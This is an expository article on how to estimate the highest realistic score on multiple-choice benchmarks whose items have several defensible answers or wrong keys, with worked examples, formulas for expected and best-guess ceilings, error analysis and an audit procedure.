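# Estimating the highest realistic score on a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions have several defensible answers

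## Why a perfect test-taker can score below 100%

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of options, used to measure what people or language models know or how well they reason. A program compares the option the test-taker picked with the one in the answer file, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match. On many benchmarks, someone who knows everything on the test can still score below 100%, because some questions have two or more options that a well-informed person could defend, while the answer file accepts only one. A test-taker who fully understands such a question still has to guess which option the file accepts, and will sometimes guess wrong.

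An item is a question and its options. The key is examiners' term for the one option that earns the point. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) call it the gold answer in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* Every other option is a distractor. Item writers mean distractors to sound plausible and be wrong, but the term still applies to one that turns out to be right.

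The chance floor is the average score from picking answers at random. It depends only on the number of options, so it is a third when every item has three options and a quarter when every item has four. If two of the four options are defensible, a random picker still matches the key a quarter of the time, but the highest realistic score falls because a perfect test-taker may choose the defensible answer that isn't in the key.

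### The item about Ash

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presents about 38,000 three-option questions on everyday social situations. In one, Ash retakes a failed test and redeems themselves, and the test-taker must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud as a result.

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) studied how plausible people find each option on its own. They collected five ratings per option on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Fifteen people rated the three options of each question, but each person saw only one of them, so nobody compared the options.

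| Option | Ratings | Average | Key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 | |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 | yes |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 | |

The key is "accomplished", the option with the lowest average, as Palta and colleagues confirm on their poster for the study.

Five ratings per option is weak evidence. If one rater had given "accomplished" a 5 instead of a 2, it would have tied with "relieved", so the order of those two is not reliable. The lead of "proud" looks firmer, because nobody rated it below 4. "Accomplished" is hardly an absurd key, since its rating of 3.6 lies between "plausible" and "likely" on the scale, and a person who passes a test on the second attempt may well feel accomplished.

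A defensible answer is an option that a competent person with all the information in the item could justify as correct. All three options seem to meet that standard. To choose between them, a reader would have to know something the item leaves out, such as whether Ash had been dreading a second failure or had worked hard to avoid one. Palta and colleagues label the item "ambiguous" because picking an answer requires an unstated assumption.

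The ideal test-taker is a hypothetical one that knows exactly which options are defensible but not which of them is the key. If it considers the three feelings equally good, it matches the key one time in three, the same as random guessing. If it instead decides that "proud" is the most natural feeling, it gets the item wrong every time. Understanding Ash's situation therefore doesn't raise the expected score on this item, and may lower it.

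### Five kinds of item

The ideal test-taker has no trouble with most items. In another Social IQa question, Alex spills freshly made food all over the floor, and the options for what Alex will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. Only mopping up is defensible, so an everyday subject does not by itself make an item ambiguous.

One question in CommonsenseQA, a five-option benchmark about general common sense, is about what friends who meet to watch a film might do plenty of. Palta and colleagues accept "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" as answers. An item is ambiguous when it has two or more equally defensible answers, one of which is the key. The ideal test-taker can rule out the options that do not fit, but must then guess among the rest. Factual questions can also be ambiguous when the answer depends on a convention that the item does not state.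 For instance, textbooks differ on whether zero is a natural number.

Options can also be defensible to different degrees, and examiners often arrange this on purpose. The item-writing guide from the US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2003) includes a question that asks for the most likely diagnosis among five diseases. The four distractors are "not totally wrong", but Guillain-Barré syndrome is the most likely. Such an item is fair as long as experts agree on the best option, and an ideal test-taker gets it right. It is unfair if experts disagree about the order, or if the key is an option they rank lower. The Ash item could belong here instead of among the ties, but the ratings alone do not settle this. The ideal test-taker's expected score on that item is a third of a point if the gap between 4.8 and 3.6 is noise, and zero if the gap is real.

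Sometimes two options are the same answer in different words. MMLU is a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version for which language models wrote extra distractors. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an MMLU-Pro item about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero" and one of the distractors is "does not change", so a test-taker who knows the physics still has to guess between them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports a logic item in the original MMLU with (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as the key and the equivalent formula F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as a distractor. Duplicates have the same effect on the score as any other tie, but they are much easier to prove because the proof doesn't depend on a judgment about something like how a character feels.

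Finally, some items are miskeyed or have no defensible key. In some of these, another option is better than the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) shows a two-option item on business etiquette in Japan. The key claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the distractor covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality, so a knowledgeable test-taker reliably loses the point. In others, every option is bad. In one Social IQa item, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good".

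Estimates of how common these faults are vary considerably between audits. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts review 100 questions from each MMLU subject, and from that they estimate that 1.54% of the benchmark has several correct answers, 0.62% has none and 1.42% has the wrong key. They found several correct answers in 11 of the 100 professional law questions and 9 of the 100 formal logic questions, but no such questions in most subjects. The BenchMarker audit, which uses language models as judges, flagged correct distractors at a rate of 10% in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro. The two audits' estimates for MMLU therefore differ by a factor of about six. Part of the gap may come from procedure, since the human experts set aside unclear questions and unclear options before they counted correct answers, and part is probably error by the automated judges. The rise from MMLU to MMLU-Pro is easier to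 believe than either rate, because the same judges produced both.

### What the key stands for

An answer file does not show why an option was marked correct. There are at least four possible reasons, and when a question has several defensible answers, the reason determines what "correct" means.

The key to an exam question usually represents a fact. This is mostly safe, but the question has to be specific enough to determine the answer. When Gema and colleagues checked MMLU's "global facts" questions against outside sources, some of the sources disagreed. On perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, data from Our World in Data seem to support the key, while Transparency International's survey conflicts with it. The professional law keys assume United States law, but the questions omit that condition, so a lawyer from another country could know their own law perfectly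 well and still be marked wrong.

In other benchmarks, the answer key records what the question writer had in mind. The crowd workers who wrote Social IQa's questions supplied two correct answers to each, and Sap and colleagues selected one of the two at random. The other was not used as a distractor, but the procedure shows that the writers themselves had more than one right answer to give. To make wrong options read like right ones, some distractors were correct answers to a different question about the same situation, such as what Alex did before the spill instead of after it. Such an option might occasionally fit the original question as well.

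Sap and colleagues also put Social IQa's answer keys to a vote. They had five workers answer each item in the portions meant for testing, and discarded the items without a majority. Each remaining key records what most of a small group chose but not how much they disagreed, since a vote of three to two produces the same entry in the answer file as a vote of five to none. The Ash item went through this vote, so presumably at least three of five workers picked "accomplished" when they saw the options side by side. Yet "accomplished" came last when other people rated the options one at a time, which is also a reasonable way to ask people what the answer is.

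A perfect test-taker can also lose points when the answer key records what actually happened next, which is not always what one would expect. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark about predicting the next event in a video, took pairs of consecutive captions, hid the end of the second one and had a language model write alternatives. The real ending is the key. Annotators who saw it among five machine-written endings judged it the best 53.5% of the time, second best 20.2% of the time, and neither 26.3% of the time. *SWAG* accepted the real ending as the key if it came first or second, and dropped any machine-written ending that the annotator had ranked above it. This removes the worst conflicts but leaves others, since annotators called a third of the machine-written endings "likely" and most items had only one annotator.

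HellaSwag, a later benchmark of the same type, takes its endings partly from video captions and partly from how-to articles. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces an item in which a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. In the answer marked correct, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In one of the other options, she gets into the bath tub with the dog. That option is worse because she is outdoors with a bucket, but people do bathe with their dogs, and this is what happened in some other video. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a language model check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's public validation set. It flagged 8.0% as having several correct options and 1.1% as having the wrong option marked correct. It found several correct options in 11.7% of the items from video captions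 and 6.2% of those from how-to articles. One would expect such a difference if a video can plausibly continue in more ways than a set of instructions can, though the caption items are also more clumsily written, which may account for some of it.

Palta and colleagues propose instead that the correct answer is the option people agree is most plausible when they judge each one separately. The right answer about Ash is "proud" by that standard but "accomplished" by majority vote. Ash is fictional, so no fact can settle the question. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber reprint the item and conclude that both answers are right, in different contexts, which seems the most sensible verdict. It is also the relevant one for estimating the highest realistic score, because what a competent person could justify from the item alone does not depend on how the benchmark's makers chose the key.

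### Three figures called an "upper bound"

Suppose a test has ten items, eight with one defensible answer and two with two equally good answers. People give three different figures for the highest possible score on such a test, often under the same name.

In one sense, the highest possible score is ten out of ten, because one ideal test-taker in four will match the answer key on both ties. But by that standard the upper bound of almost any benchmark is 100%, so the figure isn't useful. With forty such ties, an ideal test-taker would get a perfect score by luck about once in a trillion attempts. A test-taker who has already seen the answer key can get a perfect score without luck.

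Another estimate of the highest realistic score is the score good human test-takers get. This is a human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The human baseline was 87% and 84% on two samples of 900 questions for Social IQa, and 88% for SWAG. People lose points to haste and ignorance as well as ambiguity, so a human baseline can easily be too low a ceiling.

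The ideal test-taker's expected score is nine out of ten, because it is certain of eight points and averages one more from the two tied questions. The highest realistic score on a benchmark means this expected score. If the ideal test-taker picks at random among the defensible answers, its average score is called the expected ceiling. If it can tell which defensible answer is most likely to be the key, perhaps because item writers have habits, it can do somewhat better by always choosing that one, and its average score is then called the best-guess ceiling. Both ceilings are averages, so the score from a single run can be higher than either.

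Researchers have estimated similar figures for related problems. *TamilEOT* (2026), which covers detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that wrong labels put the ceiling at 97.1%. The paper stresses that this figure rests on 197 clips and one listener and is not a hard limit; a model scoring much above it would have to be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. Land and Bikel's estimate is closer to what an ideal test-taker would score. They use the answers of 114 models to estimate, for each item, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. A low value can mean a tie or a wrong key, but it can also mean that the item is too hard for even the best models they tested, which would not be a problem for an ideal test-taker.

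The choice of ceiling changes how much room for improvement there seems to be. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) attributes at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people labelled by emotion, to disagreement among labellers that no model could remove. Anyone who assumes a ceiling of 100% would count that third as room for improvement.

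## Computing the ceiling from the number of defensible answers

The expected ceiling depends on two facts about each item: how many of its options are defensible, and whether the key is one of them. Write m for the number of defensible answers. If the key is among them, an ideal test-taker that picks one at random earns the point with probability 1/m, so the item adds 1/m of a point to its expected score. That is a full point for an item with one defensible answer, half a point for a two-way tie and a third of a point for a three-way tie. A miskeyed item adds nothing, because the ideal test-taker never picks an option that it knows to be indefensible. The expected ceiling is the average over all the items:

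expected ceiling = (sum of 1/m over the items with a defensible key) ÷ (total number of items)

Items with no defensible option, such as the Social IQa question about Skylar and the stove, count as miskeyed and add 0 to the ceiling, because their keys are not defensible either. One could instead let the ideal test-taker guess among all the options, which would earn a quarter of a point on average when there are four. Gema and colleagues estimate that 0.62% of MMLU items are of this kind, so the choice changes that benchmark's ceiling by less than 0.2 percentage points.

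### Why a random choice scores 1/m

The formula works even though benchmark makers rarely draw the key at random from the defensible answers, because the ideal test-taker picks among those answers at random. Suppose a question has two defensible answers and its writer makes the first one the key 70% of the time. The ideal test-taker picks the first answer half the time and is then right 70% of the time. The other half of the time, it picks the second answer and is right 30% of the time. Its expected score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

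More generally, let q₁, q₂, …, qₘ be the probabilities that each of the m defensible answers is the key. They add up to 1 as long as the item isn't miskeyed. The test-taker picks each defensible answer with probability 1/m, so its chance of matching the key is (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ)/m, which is 1/m. This also covers an existing answer file, where one probability is 1 and the others are 0.

It does not cover a test-taker that always picks the same option. Such a test-taker would average 1/m if the benchmark's makers had chosen the answer key at random. Otherwise it scores above or below 1/m, depending on how closely its preferences match the makers'.

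AI researchers have used the same fraction to score ties. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) introduced ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. They gave a system 1 point for the correct answer and 1/k for a k-way tie that included it. They point out that declaring all the options tied earns the same score as picking one at random, given enough trials. Under this rule, an ideal test-taker could report its ties and get exactly its expected score every time. Most benchmarks accept only one option per item, so the ideal test-taker has to choose among the tied options and its score depends on luck.

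### Nedelsky's pass mark

Examiners have added up these fractions since 1954, when Leo Nedelsky proposed doing so to set the pass mark of a multiple-choice exam. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, explains that judges picture a student on the border between failing and passing, and mark the wrong answers that this student would recognise as wrong. The method assumes that the student guesses at random among the rest, so the expected score on a question is 1 divided by the number of answers left. The sum over all questions is the expected score of the weakest student who deserves to pass, which makes it a natural pass mark.

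In one example, the student has to complete a sentence comparing Marian Anderson's singing with that of other contraltos. A judge might decide that a borderline student would rule out "more well than" and "more better over" but hesitate between "better than" and "the best of". Two answers remain, so the question adds half a point to the pass mark. The medical school at the University of Calgary asks for this calculation whenever someone writes a new exam question.

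The arithmetic is the same as for the expected ceiling, but the options remain for a different reason. A better student would know that "the best of" is wrong, while more study wouldn't help the ideal test-taker choose between two right answers. Nedelsky's method also has a counterpart to the miskeyed item, since judges who don't see the key sometimes cross out the correct answer. Zieky and Perie advise that a question may be defective if several judges do this.

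The method's weak point is the judging. In *A Study of the Reliability of Nedelsky's Method*, Kastrinos and Livingston (1982) had experts judge two versions of a test that shared 25 questions. Some experts consistently set much higher pass marks than others. The experts also tended to set a higher mark the second time and to rule out different wrong answers. Counting defensible answers is probably easier than imagining what a weak student would think, since reviewers can argue about whether an option is right. But two careful reviewers may still give different values of m for the same item.

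### A benchmark of 200 items

Take an invented benchmark of 200 items with four options each, and suppose that reviewers have agreed on the counts.

| Defensible answers | Items | Points per item | Expected points | Variance from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1 | 150 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1/2 | 15 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 1/3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Miskeyed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 170 | 10.92 |

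The expected ceiling is 170/200, or 85%. With perfect luck, the ideal test-taker would match the key on all 196 items whose keyed answer is defensible and score 98%, but the odds against this are about 150 quadrillion to one. With the worst possible luck, it would score 75%. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

Of the 30 points that the ideal test-taker loses on average, 15 come from two-way ties, 8 from three-way ties, 3 from four-way ties and 4 from miskeyed items. A second defensible answer lowers the expected score on an item by half a point, much more than a third (another sixth) or a fourth (another twelfth). A miskeyed item lowers it by a full point, twice as much as a two-way tie. If ten of the 150 apparently clean items turned out to have a second defensible answer, the ceiling would fall from 85% to 82.5%.

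The ceiling has to be calculated item by item or group by group, because the average of the fractions 1/m is not 1 divided by the average of m. In this example, the 196 items with a defensible key have 1.34 defensible answers on average. Dividing 196 by 1.34 gives about 147 points, or 73%, which is far too low. *TamilEOT* combines two groups to get its 97.1%. Labels were 99.3% accurate on the 62.3% of the test set where two sources of evidence for the label agreed, and 93.5% accurate on the rest, where they disagreed.

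Audits that report how many items are ambiguous, but not how many defensible answers each has, still give a range for the ceiling. If all 46 ambiguous items in the example were two-way ties, the ceiling would be 86.5%, and if they were all four-way ties, it would be 80.75%. The rates that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU put its ceiling between 96.8% and 97.2%. The 10% rate of correct distractors that Balepur and colleagues found with automated judges would by itself lower the ceiling by at least 5 points. The disagreement between the two audits therefore affects the estimate much more than the missing counts do.

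### Luck and sampling error

A single ideal test-taker will usually not score exactly 85%. It gets either 1 or 0 on an m-way tie, with a variance of 1/m × (1 − 1/m), which is 1/4 for a two-way tie. If the guesses on different items are independent, their variances add up to 10.92 in the example, so the standard deviation is √10.92 ≈ 3.3 items, or 1.65 percentage points. About 95% of ideal test-takers would score between 82% and 88%, and a little under half would score above 85%. Nedelsky's pass mark behaves the same way, since a borderline student has about an even chance of passing, as Zieky and Perie note.

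When two ideal test-takers guess independently, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or 2.3 points. In roughly one pair out of four, one test-taker leads by 3 points or more, which would look like a real difference in ability on a leaderboard even though both understand every item equally well.

If the 200 items are the entire benchmark, luck is the only source of random error. Often, though, they are a random sample, because the benchmark was too large for reviewers to check in full. A different sample would have contained a different mix of ties and miskeyed items, so 85% is then only an estimate of the whole benchmark's ceiling. The points per item (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 0) average 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Dividing the standard deviation by √200 gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from about 81% to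 89%. A sample of 800 items would halve the standard error. The standard error is also slightly smaller if the sample covers a sizeable share of the benchmark, for instance 1.7 points if the benchmark has 1,000 items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a model's score in the same way. One part comes from which questions are in the test, because some are harder than others, and the other comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. If a new ideal test-taker took a new sample of 200 items each time, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(1.9² + 1.65²), or 2.5 points. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), also gives 2.5 points for p = 0.85 and n = 200. It therefore overstates the error of the ceiling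 itself, which is an average over all possible guesses and has only the sampling error of 1.9 points.

In most benchmarks, the items represent a larger body of possible questions, so the figure should include the sampling error. Someone who only wants to know how high a score on these exact 200 items could realistically go can leave it out. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the learner only has to master those questions.

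The figure of 1.9 points also holds only if the reviewers sampled items one by one. Items often come in groups that share a passage, a template or an author, and presumably share faults too. For model scores on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller reports a standard error of 0.44 points if the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the groups. With a sample of 200 items from twenty law exams, treating the items as independent could likewise understate the uncertainty of the ceiling.

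### Why rerunning a model may not average out its luck

If a model guesses afresh in each run, averaging its scores over several runs reduces the effect of luck. According to Miller, averaging over K runs divides the variance from random answering by K. Four runs would therefore halve the effect of luck on the ideal test-taker's score, from 1.65 points to about 0.8.

But a model may not guess afresh in each run. If it finds "proud" the most natural feeling for Ash, it will probably pick "proud" again the next time. If a model understands all 200 items and has one favourite in each tie, unrelated to which answer is the key, its score depends on how many favourites happen to match the key. It might score 82% or 88%, and would get the same score in every run. Repeating the test a hundred times would bring the score no closer to 85%.

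Wang makes a similar point with 100 true-or-false questions. One model gets 50 right and another gets 52, but the second isn't reliably better, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100 questions. Rerunning the models wouldn't reveal this variation, because neither ever changes an answer.

Real models do tend to repeat their answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 answer each question eight times, with and without a reasoning mode in which the model works through the problem before answering. On GPQA-Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (ten options), two wrong answers to the same question matched 74–77% of the time with reasoning on and 59–65% with it off. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time with four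 options and a ninth of the time with ten.

These figures cover only questions that a model got wrong at least twice, and many of those errors must be ordinary mistakes. The figures therefore don't show directly how often a model keeps choosing the same answer in a tie. But if a model did keep choosing the defensible answer that isn't the key, the results would show the same "wrong" answer each time. A majority vote over several runs doesn't help, since it returns the answer the model chooses most often.

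Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, makes the problem worse. Miller advises against it, using the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The random variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions, which reruns can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Similarly, a model that splits its answers evenly between two tied options at the normal setting averages half a point, but at temperature zero it always picks the same option and scores either 0 or 1.

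Shuffling the options helps if the model's preference is for a position, such as second in the list, because a different answer then appears there in each run, but it doesn't help if the preference is based on content. The only general remedy is to use more items. With 800 items in the same proportions, the standard deviation from luck falls to about 0.8 points even for a model that gives the same answer to an item in every run, provided its preferences are still unrelated to the keys.

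The 2.3-point gap between two test-takers also assumes that their picks are unrelated. Models trained on similar text probably favour many of the same answers, which would tend to make the gap between them smaller. Those shared preferences could also put both scores well above or well below 85%.

### The best-guess ceiling

If the ideal test-taker always picks the defensible answer likeliest to be the key, the formula becomes:

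best-guess ceiling = average over all items of the largest probability that any defensible answer is the key

If one of two defensible answers is the key with probability 0.7, the item contributes 0.7 to the best-guess ceiling, compared with 0.5 to the expected ceiling. The best-guess ceiling can't be lower than the expected ceiling, because the largest of m probabilities that add up to 1 is at least 1/m. The two ceilings are equal only if, on every item, all the defensible answers are equally likely to be the key.

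In machine learning, the corresponding idea is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the formula for two possible labels. If one label has probability η for a given case, the best possible classifier chooses the likelier label and is wrong with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller. The Bayes error is the average of these smaller probabilities. For an item with two defensible answers, the best-guess contribution is 1 minus its probability of error. The true probabilities are unknown, so they must be estimated, for instance from annotators' votes.

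Suppose the key in the invented benchmark is the longer of the two defensible answers in 70% of the two-way ties, with no such pattern in the other ties. Always choosing the longer answer earns 30 × 0.7 = 21 points on the two-way ties instead of 15. The total rises from 170 to 176, so the best-guess ceiling is 88%.

A test-taker that has noticed the habit may not exploit it fully. When one button wins 70% of the time and another wins 30%, people often press them in roughly those proportions, which psychologists call probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* shows that always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while matching wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. On the 30 two-way ties, matching would earn 17.4 points instead of 21, for a total score of 86.2%.

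A language model whose answers vary from run to run could end up in the same position. If it chose the longer answer in 70% of runs, it would average 86.2%, but at temperature zero it would always choose the longer answer and score 88%. Temperature can therefore affect a model's average score as well as how much its score varies between runs. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

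### Do keys follow habits?

An advantage of 70 to 30 is plausible, at least for questions that nobody has edited to remove such patterns. *Guess where*, a study of where the correct answer sits among the options, found that people who write a single question prefer the middle positions to the ends by up to 3 or 4 to 1. At those ratios, if the habit carried over to a tie between a middle option and an end option, the middle one would be the key 75% to 80% of the time. Professional test makers remove most of this effect by balancing their keys across positions, and shuffling the options would also remove it.

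Other habits show up in the wording of the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained small models to pick the key from the options alone. Even DeBERTa, which has about 500 million parameters, reached significant accuracy on held-out items. The exceptions were MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two benchmarks with ten options, where DeBERTa failed to learn from the training items at all.

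This is evidence that keys are partly predictable, but not that ties are. A program that sees only the options may do well by spotting absurd distractors, which the ideal test-taker has already ruled out. It may also infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One can choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the other three don't break down naturally, so the question is probably about recycling. An ideal test-taker can already read the question, so inferring it doesn't help. Only a cue that separates one defensible answer from another raises the best-guess ceiling, and measuring that effect would require testing a model on the ties alone.

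A model's position preference can also be mistaken for a pattern in where the keyed answers are placed. If a model favours the second option and the keyed answer happens to be second more often than usual, the model scores above chance without having learned anything. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) dealt with this for legal benchmarks by moving the keyed answer to each position in turn. The model with the strongest position preference was not the best at finding the keyed answer without the question.

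When there are few ties, chance can easily look like a habit. If length were unrelated to which answer is the key, the key would still be the longer answer in at least 21 of 30 ties about 2% of the time. Someone who tries twenty unrelated rules has about a one in three chance of finding at least one that works this well by accident. A habit should raise the best-guess ceiling only if it also holds on items that weren't used to find it.

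### Scores above the expected ceiling

The expected ceiling of 85% on the invented benchmark is not a strict bound, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. An ideal test-taker will score 88% fairly often by luck alone, and a pattern in the answer keys raises its average to 88%.

A much higher score is harder to explain. An ideal test-taker would reach 92% about once in 45,000 attempts if it guessed at random, and about once in 120 if it exploited the 70% habit. The model may also have trained on the test set. Ushio and colleagues suggest treating a score near or above the best achievable one as a possible sign of this.

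It is worth checking the ceiling before accusing a model of cheating, though. Ushio and colleagues show a case where a model beat an estimated limit because the estimate was wrong. The estimate was for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and used labels from people who had seen only the shrunken pictures. The original labels were closer to what people would have given the full-size images, so the new labellers' uncertainty made the estimated minimum error rate too high, and a good image model made fewer errors than the estimate allowed. The equivalent mistake in a multiple-choice benchmark is to count an option as defensible when an expert could rule it out. If 20 of the 30 two-way ties actually had only one defensible answer, the expected ceiling would be 90%, and a score of 92% would be unremarkable.

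## Finding the items with several defensible answers

The ceiling formulas use a count of defensible answers, which an answer file doesn't contain, so people have to read the items and judge them. The 85% figure for the invented benchmark assumed that reviewers had already done this and agreed.

### The audit, step by step

1. Draw items at random from the whole benchmark, before looking at how any model answered them.
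2. Remove the key and shuffle the options.
3. Find about five people per item who know the subject, and have them judge each option on its own: could a competent person justify this answer from the item alone?
4. Show them the full item and ask for every acceptable option, not just the best one.
5. Ask whether any acceptable option is better than the others, and allow "no difference" as a reply.
6. Let reviewers who disagree compare their reasons. Record their first and final verdicts, with a sentence of explanation for each accepted option.
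7. Reveal the key and count the defensible answers.

Reviewers who know the official answer can easily persuade themselves that it is right, so it stays hidden until the end. When Chizhov and colleagues had a language model annotate HellaSwag, however, they told it which ending was meant to be right so that the audit wouldn't depend on the model solving the items itself. That makes sense for a reviewer who may not know the answer, but it may also make the reviewer less likely to question the official one.

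Reviewers should be free to look up facts, since the ideal test-taker knows them, but they shouldn't search for the question itself until they have given their verdicts, because the source often includes the official answer. Gema and colleagues encouraged their experts to look for the original source of each MMLU question, which is a good way to catch copying errors. Such errors probably explain many of the 33 wrong keys among the 100 virology questions they checked.

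The right reviewers depend on the benchmark. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a native speaker reviewed a set of Thai exams and found many questions with cultural biases and ambiguous wording that a translation can hide. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions.

Judging options separately takes many people if each person may see only one option per item, as in the study by Palta and colleagues. Five verdicts on each of four options then require 20 people per item, and 200 items require 4,000 judgments. This is feasible for questions about everyday life but hardly for law or medicine. An alternative that needs fewer people is to show one expert the options one at a time, in random order, and collect a verdict on each before showing the next.

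When reviewers disagree about a fact, they can look it up, and one of them will usually change their answer. If they agree on the facts and still defend different answers, the item is probably ambiguous, and their written reasons should show which detail the question leaves out. For a question about the smallest natural number, a reviewer might write "depends on whether zero counts".

### What a single choice conceals

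Benchmark makers who check their items usually ask people for the one best answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind of forced choice leaves out other answers the rater may find reasonable, while a "response set" contains every option the rater finds reasonable. The paper is about a slightly different task, in which people rate a language model's outputs, for example as toxic or not, and researchers use the ratings to check an automated judge.

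Suppose 100 reviewers consider an item on which only options A and B are in contention.

| What the reviewers believe | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 accept only A, 40 accept only B | 60 | 40 |
| All accept both, and 60 happen to pick A | 60 | 40 |
| All accept only A | 100 | 0 |
| All accept both, and everyone picks A because it comes first | 100 | 0 |

A vote of 60 to 40 can come from reviewers who disagree about which answer is better or from reviewers who all think the two answers are equally good. Even a unanimous vote doesn't rule out equally good answers, because the reviewers may all have the same habit when choosing between them.

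Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Let θ be the list of shares of reviewers who hold each possible response set, and let F be the table of probabilities that someone with a given set picks each option. If nobody makes mistakes, the vote shares are O = Fθ. Four options allow 15 non-empty response sets, so θ contains 14 independent numbers (the shares add up to 1), but the vote shares contain only three. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without mistakes, the vote shares determine θ only if the form has a separate reply for every response set. On a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" as a third reply is enough if reviewers always use it when both answers are reasonable. On a four-option item, a tick box beside each option lets reviewers record any response set.

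Their simulations also give some idea of how many reviewers an audit needs. With a single rating per item, the yes-or-no verdict differed from that of the whole simulated population on 30% of items. When the form offered a reply for every response set, one rating per item was as useful for choosing an automated judge as three forced choices.

### When two answers are equally good

An acceptable answer can still be worse than another, as in the medical examiners' question about the most likely diagnosis. The audit therefore needs a rule for deciding when the difference is too small to matter.

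Palta and colleagues collected data that can be used to test such rules. They sampled 125 items each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and gathered five plausibility ratings for each of the 1,000 options. Other annotators saw the full items and voted for the best answer. Each item received five votes, and five more if no option led by at least two votes.

In both benchmarks, the option with the highest average rating was not the key in 22.4% of items. Palta and colleagues read these items and found that most had a visible problem, usually an ambiguous question or an option that didn't fit the question. Most items in a comparison group had no prominent problem.

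Treating the top-rated option as the only defensible one would set the ceiling too low, at 77.6%, because all the items in that 22.4% would count as miskeyed. When people saw the full items, their most popular answer matched the key 89% of the time on Social IQa and 87% on CommonsenseQA. Even on the items where the top-rated option was not the key, the most popular answer matched the key about 70% of the time. Some of the mismatches must therefore be noise in the ratings or small differences that disappear when people compare the options directly.

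The 22.4% rate also doesn't estimate how many items are ambiguous, because it leaves out ties in which the key happened to get the highest rating and includes items on which one unusual rating moved another option to the top. Agreement on Social IQa was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Items with a smaller gap between the two highest average ratings tended to have less agreement in the vote, but the correlation was only about 0.4.

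One could instead accept every option whose average is within some margin of the highest. The averages for the item about Ash were 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", which is the key. With a margin of half a point, only "proud" is defensible, so the item is miskeyed and adds nothing to the ceiling. With a margin of one point, "relieved" is defensible too, but the key still isn't. With a margin of 1.5 points, all three options are defensible and the item adds a third of a point to the ceiling. We can't tell from the data which margin is right, because the gap of 1.2 between "proud" and "accomplished" has a standard error of about 0.7.

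A rule based on verdicts and reasons is easier to apply:

- An option is acceptable if, after discussion, at least four of five reviewers say that a competent person could justify it from the item alone.
- An acceptable option drops out if at least four of five reviewers say that the same rival is better. The remaining options count as equally defensible.

The reply "no difference" is essential for the second part. Without it, five people choosing at random between two equally good answers would split four to one or five to nothing in three cases out of eight, and the rule would wrongly count one answer as better.

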